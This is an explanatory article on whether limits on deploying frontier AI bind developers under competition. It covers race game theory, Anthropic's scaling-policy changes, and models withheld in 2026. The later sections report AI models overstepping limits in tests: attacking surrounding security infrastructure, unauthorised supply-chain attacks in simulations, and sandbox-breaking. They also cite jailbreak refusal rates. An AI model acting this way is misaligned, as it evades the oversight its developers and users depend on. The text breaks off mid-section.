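# Binding limits on the deployment of highly capable AI models under competition

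## What a deployment limit is and what makes it binding

A deployment limit, or deployment cap, is a rule that forbids, delays or restricts the use of an AI model that meets a stated condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be a test result, such as a model's success at breaking into computer networks, or an official's finding that a release would be dangerous. Deployment limits mostly concern frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Developers have written limits into their own safety policies, legislators have put them into bills and statutes, and some researchers want states to agree on them by treaty.

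A developer that obeys a limit gives up revenue, and perhaps its lead, while a rival with a similar model may go ahead. A limit is binding when a developer follows it even when breaking it would otherwise benefit the developer, because someone else can detect the breach and stop or punish it. A company that holds a model back out of conviction may do as much good in the short term, but no one else can hold it to that choice, so a new board or a bad quarter can end the restraint.

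### Four kinds of deployment

Deployment means putting a model to use, and a developer can do that in four ways. It can run the model inside its own organisation or give access to selected partners. It can offer the model to the public as a service, through an app or through an interface that other companies' software calls. Or it can publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, so that anyone with the hardware can run a copy. These four categories are based on who can use the model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open.

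The developer can take back the first three. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends staged release for this reason. A developer would start with a few chosen customers on a hosted service, where it can update or shut down every instance. It would publish the weights, which nobody can recall, only once it is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk.

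A limit on one kind of deployment leaves the others open, and each is valuable on its own. A developer that may not publish weights can still sell access, and one that may not sell access can still use the model for its own coding and research, which is the largest gap. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) starts from the prediction that companies will deploy the most advanced systems internally first. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that internal versions often run with fewer safeguards than public ones, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request, and that staff may let them edit company code or launch training runs. They describe internal use as upstream of public release, because a company that automates part of its research with an unreleased model reaches the next model sooner. Under a ban on release alone, a developer may therefore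 lose its sales but keep most of its technical lead, and outsiders lose the user reports and independent tests that a public product generates.

The legal definition of "deploy" determines how much of a law applies to a developer's internal use of a model. In California's SB 53 of 2025 (AGORA 2025, *California SB 53 September 2025*), "deploy" means making a frontier model available to a third party. A developer must therefore publish a transparency report when it releases a new model to third parties, but not when it only uses the model internally. A large developer must still describe in its published safety framework how it manages the risks of internal use, and send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of those risks, by default every three months. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, including incidents that arise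 from internal use. Kwon and Casper found a larger gap in a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill defines "deploy" as release outside the developer's custody, so its prohibition on non-compliant deployment cannot apply to a model that the developer keeps in its custody.

This is called leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to developers, products or countries that the limit does not cover. Leakage can happen within a single company, when the activity moves from public service to internal use. The more familiar form is movement abroad. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) expected AI to be prone to this form because private AI companies can generally relocate easily.

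### Six tests, and the matter of timing

Whether a limit binds depends on six things, and a limit that does well on five of them may still fail on the sixth.

1. Somebody has the legal or practical power to stop the deployment. A court order is legal power. Control of the data centres that host the model is practical power, and it can work with no statute behind it.
2. Outsiders can check the trigger. A score on a named test, which a third party can run again, is checkable. Kwon and Casper give an example of the opposite from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models: a developer must reassess a model when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that changes have "materially undermined" its earlier safety case, and the developer is the one who judges that.
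3. Someone other than the developer decides whether the model meets the condition.
4. Breach costs the developer more than it gains.
5. The limit covers rivals as well. This includes rivals abroad and, where weights are public, anyone able to build on them.
6. There is no cheap exit. Many limits contain an escape clause, a provision that lets a party relax its own limit, for example when a rival does not observe a similar one. Some need no clause: Anthropic could drop its pledge to pause in 2026 by rewriting its own policy.

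Timing matters for all six. A limit that takes effect before release can prevent harm, while a later one can only recall the model, as the US government did with its June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline. A recall can shut down a hosted service, but it can't undo what users have already done with the model, and it can't retrieve published weights. Review before release also needs a rule for whether the developer may release the model or must wait if the reviewer misses a deadline, and that rule can matter more than the standard of review. Internal use may offer no clear moment for review because, as Kwon and Casper note, a model can move gradually from experiment to daily reliance without any single event that anyone would call deployment.

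The chemical industry has tried a code that fails most of these tests. After the Bhopal disaster and a long decline in public opinion, the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Firms chose their own targets and assessed themselves, and no third party had to verify the results. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist." When *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined the programme, the association had not expelled any firm for falling short.

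King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared plants with others of similar size in the same line of business. They found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members. In one set of regressions members improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between firms, and they warn that members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully at the start. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but membership seems to have added little or nothing. The nuclear industry's equivalent, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had a regulator's backing. It twice passed its own assessment of a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*,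 an article from the Tuck School of Business, King concludes that effective programmes judge compliance impartially and get coercive power from outside, through campaign groups or the threat of government regulation.

### A game with two developers

A simple game shows the competitive pressure. Developers A and B each have a finished model that meets the trigger. Each decides once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to release it or wait. The payoffs below are only illustrative.

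| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| A releases | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If developer B waits, developer A gets 8 by releasing and 5 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 3 by releasing and 1 by waiting. Releasing is better for A in both cases, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore release and get 3 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had waited. This prisoner's dilemma can arise even when neither developer is reckless or badly informed and both sincerely prefer that everybody wait.

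Now add a punishment for release. What counts is the expected penalty, the probability of a sanction multiplied by its size. A fine of 8 with an even chance of enforcement is an expected penalty of 4. If the chance of enforcement is one in ten, the fine has to exceed 30 before the expected penalty passes 3. (This treats developers as indifferent to risk, which real boards are not.)

Releasing gains A 3 points if B waits and 2 points if B releases. An expected penalty above 3 therefore makes waiting the better choice whatever B does, while a penalty below 2 changes nothing. If the penalty is between 2 and 3, each developer prefers to release if the other waits and to wait if the other releases. The stable outcome is that one releases and the other waits, though each would rather be the one that releases. A penalty in this range can therefore halve the number of dangerous releases, but one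 developer still releases.

A penalty on only one developer does worse. If A faces an expected penalty above 2 and B faces none, B releases and A's best reply is to wait, which leaves A with 1 and B with 8. The public is still exposed to B's model, and A has a strong reason to lobby against the rule or move. Coverage of rivals is therefore a separate test from the cost of breach, because a severe rule on one company can fully meet the cost test without covering its rivals.

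A competitor-contingent commitment is a promise to observe a limit on condition that rivals observe it too. It is meant to keep both sides within the limit without any penalty. This works only if A and B can each see what the other is doing in time to respond. Neither can then exceed the limit while the other keeps to it, so the choice is between 5 each if both observe it and 3 each if neither does.

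Askell and her colleagues, then all at OpenAI, analysed the same payoff structure using variables instead of numbers. They identified five factors that favour cooperation: high trust that the other side will cooperate, a large shared gain if both do, a small loss for a party that cooperates alone, a small gain for a party that cheats, and a large shared loss if both cheat. Sanctions and fines change the payoffs from cheating, which are the 8 and the 3 in the table. Other measures build trust, and the paper recommends several, including joint research and opening more of AI development to oversight.

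Trust does not always help. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B's waiting. A's average gain from release in the table is 2 + *p*, so the penalty needed to hold A back rises as A grows more confident that B will wait, because A gains more from release when B waits. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this exception for games of this kind. They also assume that companies are driven only by profit, which they consider a worst case and do not believe, and that a company either develops responsibly or does not. Modeling the game as played only once probably understates the prospects for cooperation, since companies that meet repeatedly can retaliate and build a reputation.

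### What the models of AI races add

Much of this literature builds on an early formal model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, or "enmity", is how much a team minds another team winning.

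Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more than watching a rival win, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The reduction also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, and it wins with probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that figure exceeds 1, teams choose full safety. These choices form the Nash equilibrium, where no team gains by changing only its own choice.

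With μ = 1 and full enmity, the formula puts the chance of disaster at 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. With two teams, halving the enmity reduces the risk to zero. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar quantity, *W*, for a race between two states. *W* is the size of the winner's advantage, and the loser of a safe race gets 1 − *W*. Whether self-interest favours a moratorium depends partly on *W*.

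Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race in their model is safest when nobody knows who is ahead. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the risk rises from one half to two thirds once the teams learn their own capabilities, or everyone's. This is a weak argument against the transparency on which every checkable trigger depends, because each team in the model chooses its safety level once and can never react. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms watch each other and can change speed at any moment. Secrecy then makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its internal capabilities until it deploys them can build a lead before its rival responds. Developers today react to one another within weeks, so the second model seems much closer to their situation.

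Fudenberg and Koh also show that firms can sometimes sustain restraint without outside enforcement. The two firms in their analysis care only about profit, but a disaster would end both firms' profits, and it becomes more likely the further the leading model gets ahead of safety, which advances steadily. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate danger both are equilibria, and at high danger only restraint is. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the size of a catastrophe has no deterrent effect, because the catastrophe enters every player's payoff whoever deploys first and so cancels out of the decision. The paper argues for deterring uncertified deployment in advance.

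The two-developer game shows where these papers differ. Suppose both developers lose an extra 5 if either releases. If B releases, A suffers that loss whatever it does, so the 5 doesn't affect A's choice and A releases too. If B waits, A's own release would cause the loss, so A prefers to wait. Both waiting and both releasing are now stable, and with these numbers A waits only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to wait. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar position in a fuller model. When risk is high, firms want to stop if and only if their rivals stop, and when they cannot monitor one another well, the result is a war of attrition. Fear of a shared disaster can therefore substitute for a penalty, but only between developers who can verify each other's restraint and who agree that the danger is large. Agreement about the danger looks harder to achieve than verification.

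*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much is lost when only one developer holds back, though it models the pace of research rather than deployment. In its calibration, three racing labs go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts in 18 months. A shared rule on research effort would stretch that to 69 months. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost. The figures deserve little weight, because Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and tuned the intensity of the contest until the labs raced at that speed. The finding that one lab slowing alone achieves much less than all three slowing together depends less on those choices, and it agrees with the simple game.

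Pressure also seems to be strongest on whoever is behind. In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium of restraint, the leader pauses and the follower races until it catches up. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half, with a prize for finishing ahead. Players who fell behind chose the unsafe move more often. The unsafe move also had a higher payoff in every round, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often real companies would compromise on safety. But it suggests that a limit designed for the leading developer also needs to bind the second and third.

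### When safety wins customers

All of this assumes that a developer gains by releasing early, and it may not. Askell and colleagues set out the case that markets reward caution, because buyers who can tell safe products from unsafe ones pay more for the safe ones, and an accident damages a company's reputation and leads to lawsuits and new regulation. Suppose customers leave a developer that releases early for one that waits, so that in the table a lone releaser gets 4 instead of 8 and the one that waits gets 4 instead of 1. Each developer then does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so no fine is needed.

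Competition probably already rewards caution for some products. A bank choosing a model to handle its accounts has good reason to prefer the developer that tested longer. This incentive is weaker in the cases for which people want deployment limits. Customers can rarely judge how safe a complex model is. The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen are mostly people who never bought the product, and the damage can exceed what any company is able to pay. Developers also can't lose customers over a model they use only internally.

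Askell and colleagues also concede that their analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage to moving first. In many industries, later entrants do better because they learn from the pioneer's research and mistakes. Where that holds, a developer gives up little by waiting, and a modest penalty is enough to make it keep to a limit.

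## Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The voluntary policy committed Anthropic to hold back its models whenever its safeguards fell behind their capabilities, though no rival had to do the same. Anthropic withdrew the commitment in February 2026 and gave competition as one of its main reasons.

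### A pause tied to safety levels

Version 1.0 consisted of if-then rules. If a model reached a certain capability, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models it had in 2023, and ASL-3 was stricter. Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced version 3.0 that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away.

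PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026) quotes the original wording of Anthropic's policy, which says the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outruns the company's ability to comply with its safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment. Anthropic stated the commitment more directly in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which it called a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It repeated the sentence in version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last edition before the rewrite.

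The pledge had an escape clause from the start. Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was scaling AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the clause to a much more ordinary situation. If another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that its model would add little to the existing risk. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The pause therefore already depended on rivals sixteen months before the widely reported rewrite of February 2026.

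Anthropic also loosened the trigger and the safeguards. The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that version 2.0 turned one threshold, a model's ability to replicate and adapt on its own, into a checkpoint that led to more testing instead of stricter safeguards. Version 2.0 also replaced tests fixed in advance with a general argument that a model was still far enough from a threshold. Version 2.2, of May 2025, no longer required ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger with biological weapons came from many users getting around a model's safeguards, and much less from the few employees able to steal the weights. That is plausible, but Anthropic lowered the standard in the same month that it first activated ASL-3 and had to meet it.

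### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It lists both for each dangerous capability. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the two are nearly the same. Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections, which it expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry.

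Anthropic's recommendations for developers and its own plans differ greatly for AI that could automate the work of top research teams. It recommends that a developer show that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious research projects on security, keep central logs of all critical development work, and audit Claude's behaviour systematically. It says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI this advanced.

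Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its deployed models every three to six months, explaining whether it believes their benefits justify their risks. The reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally, including any it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. This partly closes the gap around internal use, although the analysis of such a model may appear up to 30 days after Anthropic determines that it poses significantly greater risks. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead.

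The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must approve any report that relies heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis. This is the argument that its own models add relatively little to the danger that other developers' systems already pose. In these cases, Anthropic must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, and what it has done to encourage regulation. The old escape clause remains in the form of this approval procedure, and both approving bodies are part of Anthropic.

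Anthropic must also keep a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. It describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments, and it grades its own progress. One goal was to develop an internal method for finding ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters that would do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, based on its own comparison with bounty programmes run between April and September. The result may well be sound, but Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

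### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to version 3.0 contains the competitor-contingent commitments. Anthropic kept the same three scenarios in version 3.4 of July 2026, the latest edition.

| What Anthropic must believe | What it would then do |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, until and unless it no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
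| There is strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable frontier model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | Meet or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge this, and delay development and deployment as needed until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at comparable or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

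If two rivals are close behind Anthropic and one of them is careless, Anthropic has no commitment to delay, because it has no clear lead and not every competitor can show that its models are safe. This is when competitive pressure is strongest and a limit would matter most.

The standard of evidence also favours release. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and says it will then use its best judgment. But each commitment applies only when there is clear or strong evidence about rivals, so without that evidence Anthropic is free to release its models.

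Under the new terms, Anthropic's commitment to delay lapses once the company stops believing that it has a significant lead, even if no competitor has released a comparable model. Press accounts made the terms sound tighter. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

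Both commitments to delay also depend on the term "highly capable", which Anthropic defines by a model's ability to automate AI research. A model that could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen would not qualify on that ground alone. Anthropic plans to address that danger by extending its ASL-3 protections to more uses and sending policymakers recommendations on early detection, but it does not promise to delay.

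Anthropic has revised the research threshold twice since February. In version 3.0, a model was highly capable if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if the pace of AI progress had doubled, plausibly in part because of automated research, and seemed likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, their combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the pace would make it 81-fold (9 × 9).

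The July revision specifies that this test compares the actual pace with past trends, not with the pace developers would manage without AI. If AI did much of the research while other sources of progress ran out, the overall rate might stay flat and the test would not be met. Anthropic reasons that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which a flat trend does not suggest. It also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize." A developer that can redefine such a threshold as its models approach it has a good deal of control over whether the threshold is ever met.

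Other revisions tightened the policy a little. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases that the appendix does not cover. Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Without such a request, Anthropic must commission a review only when a report covers highly capable models and its public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. Reviewers publish their opinions but cannot stop a release.

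The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to have safeguards in place before deploying a model with a listed dangerous capability. OpenAI could relax them only after rigorously confirming that a competitor had developed or released such a model without comparable protection. It also had to judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. If OpenAI was unsure about a competitor, its limit stayed in force, whereas Anthropic's commitment to delay doesn't begin until Anthropic has good evidence.

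Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 was looser. The company described some of its measures as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The company set no test for deciding when that condition was met. Under all three documents, the developer itself judged its rivals' conduct and could rewrite the terms.

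### Why Anthropic gave up the pledge

Anthropic says it faces a collective action problem. The risk depends on every frontier developer, so a careful company that stops alone may change little. Anthropic also argues that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

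Anthropic also says it probably could not have met the higher safety levels alone. RAND, a US research institute, grades the security of model weights on a scale whose top level, SL5, is meant to stop the most capable state attackers. RAND considers SL5 "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it would require help from the national security community. Anthropic had hoped governments would be ready to provide such help by the time its models needed it, but federal policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of its own policy.

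It was also harder than Anthropic had expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available before such studies finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act.

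An ambiguous threshold is a particular problem when crossing it is expensive. Under the old policy, the company that would lose money from a pause also decided whether its model had crossed the threshold, so it had an incentive to say that the model had not. Anthropic came close to this position with one of its thresholds for AI research. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like." Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, so this is not evidence of bad faith, but it shows how much depended on a judgment that no outsider could check.

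A company can perhaps report danger more frankly if the finding no longer forces it to pause. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) somewhat supports this. It rates as very unlikely the possibility that Anthropic has failed to notice severe, pervasive misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend across all kinds of situations. But it rates Anthropic as only "somewhat likely" to mitigate the catastrophic harm if such misalignment existed. A company has little reason to publish a judgment like that under a policy that considers only whether a model has passed a threshold.

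### Whether a lone pause makes the world less safe

The claim about lone pauses is the most important part of Anthropic's case because any developer could use it against any unilateral limit. Let *r* be the risk that releasing Anthropic's model would add, and let *d* be the extra risk from rivals if Anthropic paused and therefore did less safety research and had less influence on the industry. A lone pause makes the world less safe only if *d* is greater than *r*.

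For misuse, *r* may be small, because a criminal who can't get help from Claude can turn to an equally capable rival model with weaker safeguards. But a badly aligned Claude adds a danger of its own, however many other badly aligned models exist. The argument therefore works better for the pathogen thresholds than for automated research, yet automated research is where Anthropic has the strongest reasons not to pause.

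Anthropic's argument depends mainly on the risk of losing its place at the frontier. But a developer that pauses only public release keeps most of its technical lead, at least for a few months, though it loses revenue that pays for research. Anthropic could have kept a narrower promise not to release a model without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 instead dropped the unconditional promise for both training and release.

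In Gan's model of racing labs, a slowdown by one lab alone keeps a little of its benefit. The model omits the loss of safety research and influence that Anthropic's argument depends on, so it cannot show whether that argument is right. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared, in which one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, had "not yet arisen."

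If every developer accepts the argument, all of them release their models, as in the two-developer game. Anthropic recognises this and proposes regulation by third parties, who would decide whether each developer's case for safety is good enough. It is less clear why a company that expects such a race should give up its own promise before the regulation exists, since doing so leaves it with less to offer in exchange for other developers' promises.

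### The objections

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), credits Anthropic with announcing the change in advance but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on. He thinks this makes future coordination harder, both between developers and with governments, and asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. He also reports the opposing view of Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it had made the commitments and advocated the rewrite. Karnofsky considers the specific commitments a mistake and aspirational goals the better strategy.

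Mowshowitz's point about trust applies to the appendix. A commitment that depends on what competitors do is useful only if they believe it, and a rival deciding whether to wait for Anthropic now has to consider that Anthropic withdrew its previous promise before having to carry out the hard part. The rewrite also gives rivals a respectable precedent for relaxing their own rules.

In a second post, on the details of the new policy, Zvi concludes that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment," since Anthropic can change the contents at any time and most of the decisions depend on what it considers a strong argument. He cites Peter Wildeford, who holds that if Anthropic does not follow the rules it recommends to everyone, at least while it leads, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed. He also cites a commenter called aysja, who responds to the argument about ambiguous thresholds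 that if Anthropic cannot trust itself to measure the capabilities that would trigger a pause, that is another reason to doubt self-governance.

These critics are right that the new policy depends on trust. They are less convincing if they imply that the old one did not.

### Whether the old pledge ever bound Anthropic

The pledge did change what Anthropic did, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed filters that screen users' questions and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. It turned the safeguards on in May 2025, although it was not certain that it had to. Anthropic reports that it could meet ASL-3 at reasonable cost, so these steps did not test whether it would give up a large advantage to keep its word. It rewrote the policy before its models reached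 the higher levels, where compliance would have been much more burdensome.

No outsider could enforce the pledge. Anthropic chose the tests, judged the results and decided what followed. In October 2024 it reported several of its own lapses, including finishing one round of evaluations three days late and running others without basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it deserves credit for publishing them. But they led to no sanction, and part of Anthropic's remedy was to extend the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

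Leaving the pledge was also easy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the current policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. The policy provides for an outside review about once a year of whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not of whether its decisions were sound.

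California's SB 53 requires a published safety framework, which could in principle give a company's promises legal force. Anthropic meets the requirement with its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), takes this as a sign that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

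That leaves reputation as the main penalty. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, so the company could lose staff if it broke a promise. Investors seem not to have minded the rewrite much. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) puts the company's value at $2 trillion on its first day of public trading, nine months after the rewrite, and at about $1.3 trillion by the end of November.

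Anthropic has meanwhile continued to restrain itself when it chooses to. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had paused general releases of new advanced models, though he still calls a general pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable." Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news.

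## Models that developers held back in 2026

Before Anthropic paused its releases in November 2026, it and OpenAI had already spent much of the year keeping models, or parts of them, from the public. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners from April. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but reserved its strongest hacking functions for a small group, and later that month it cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The developers made these decisions themselves, and no statute required them. (The limited preview of GPT-5.6 was different, since the US government had requested it.)

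### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws would help attackers as well as defenders. That skill did not trigger the commitments to delay in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which concern automated AI research.

The restriction has since become a standing arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two releases of 9 November use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want Mythos must apply through a verification programme. Seven months after the first restriction, the public can use a model of this class, but not its full abilities in those two fields.

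Access has since widened. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's enterprise customers can use Mythos without joining the cyber programme, through a product that scans their code for flaws. Fable 5.2 also blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than the previous version. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean that it has removed mostly mistaken blocks, but a looser filter would also block fewer requests.

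Anthropic now withholds capabilities mostly through the filters. In its test of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, while Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to everyone, rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards switched off.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had a written trigger. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

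- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach this level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because its training data might have contained some of the answers, OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a single file.

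OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, and released the model after concluding that they reduced the risk enough. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got access on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days.

Most users did not get help with advanced cybersecurity work. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers with full access included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name them. OpenAI planned to extend access to more defenders later but set no date. In November it tightened the rule for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi quotes OpenAI's plan in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*: at launch, only a smaller, separately approved group would get a model that refused fewer cybersecurity requests.

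The public uses the same model as the testers, so this restriction depends on refusals and filters. When OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's rules, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve requests got past Astra's refusals, but OpenAI also runs separate filters.

The evidence on Astra's own conduct was mixed. OpenAI ran tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain in simulations. These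 findings come from different tests, so they can both be right. OpenAI alone decided that the evidence justified a release.

### Two pauses in OpenAI's training

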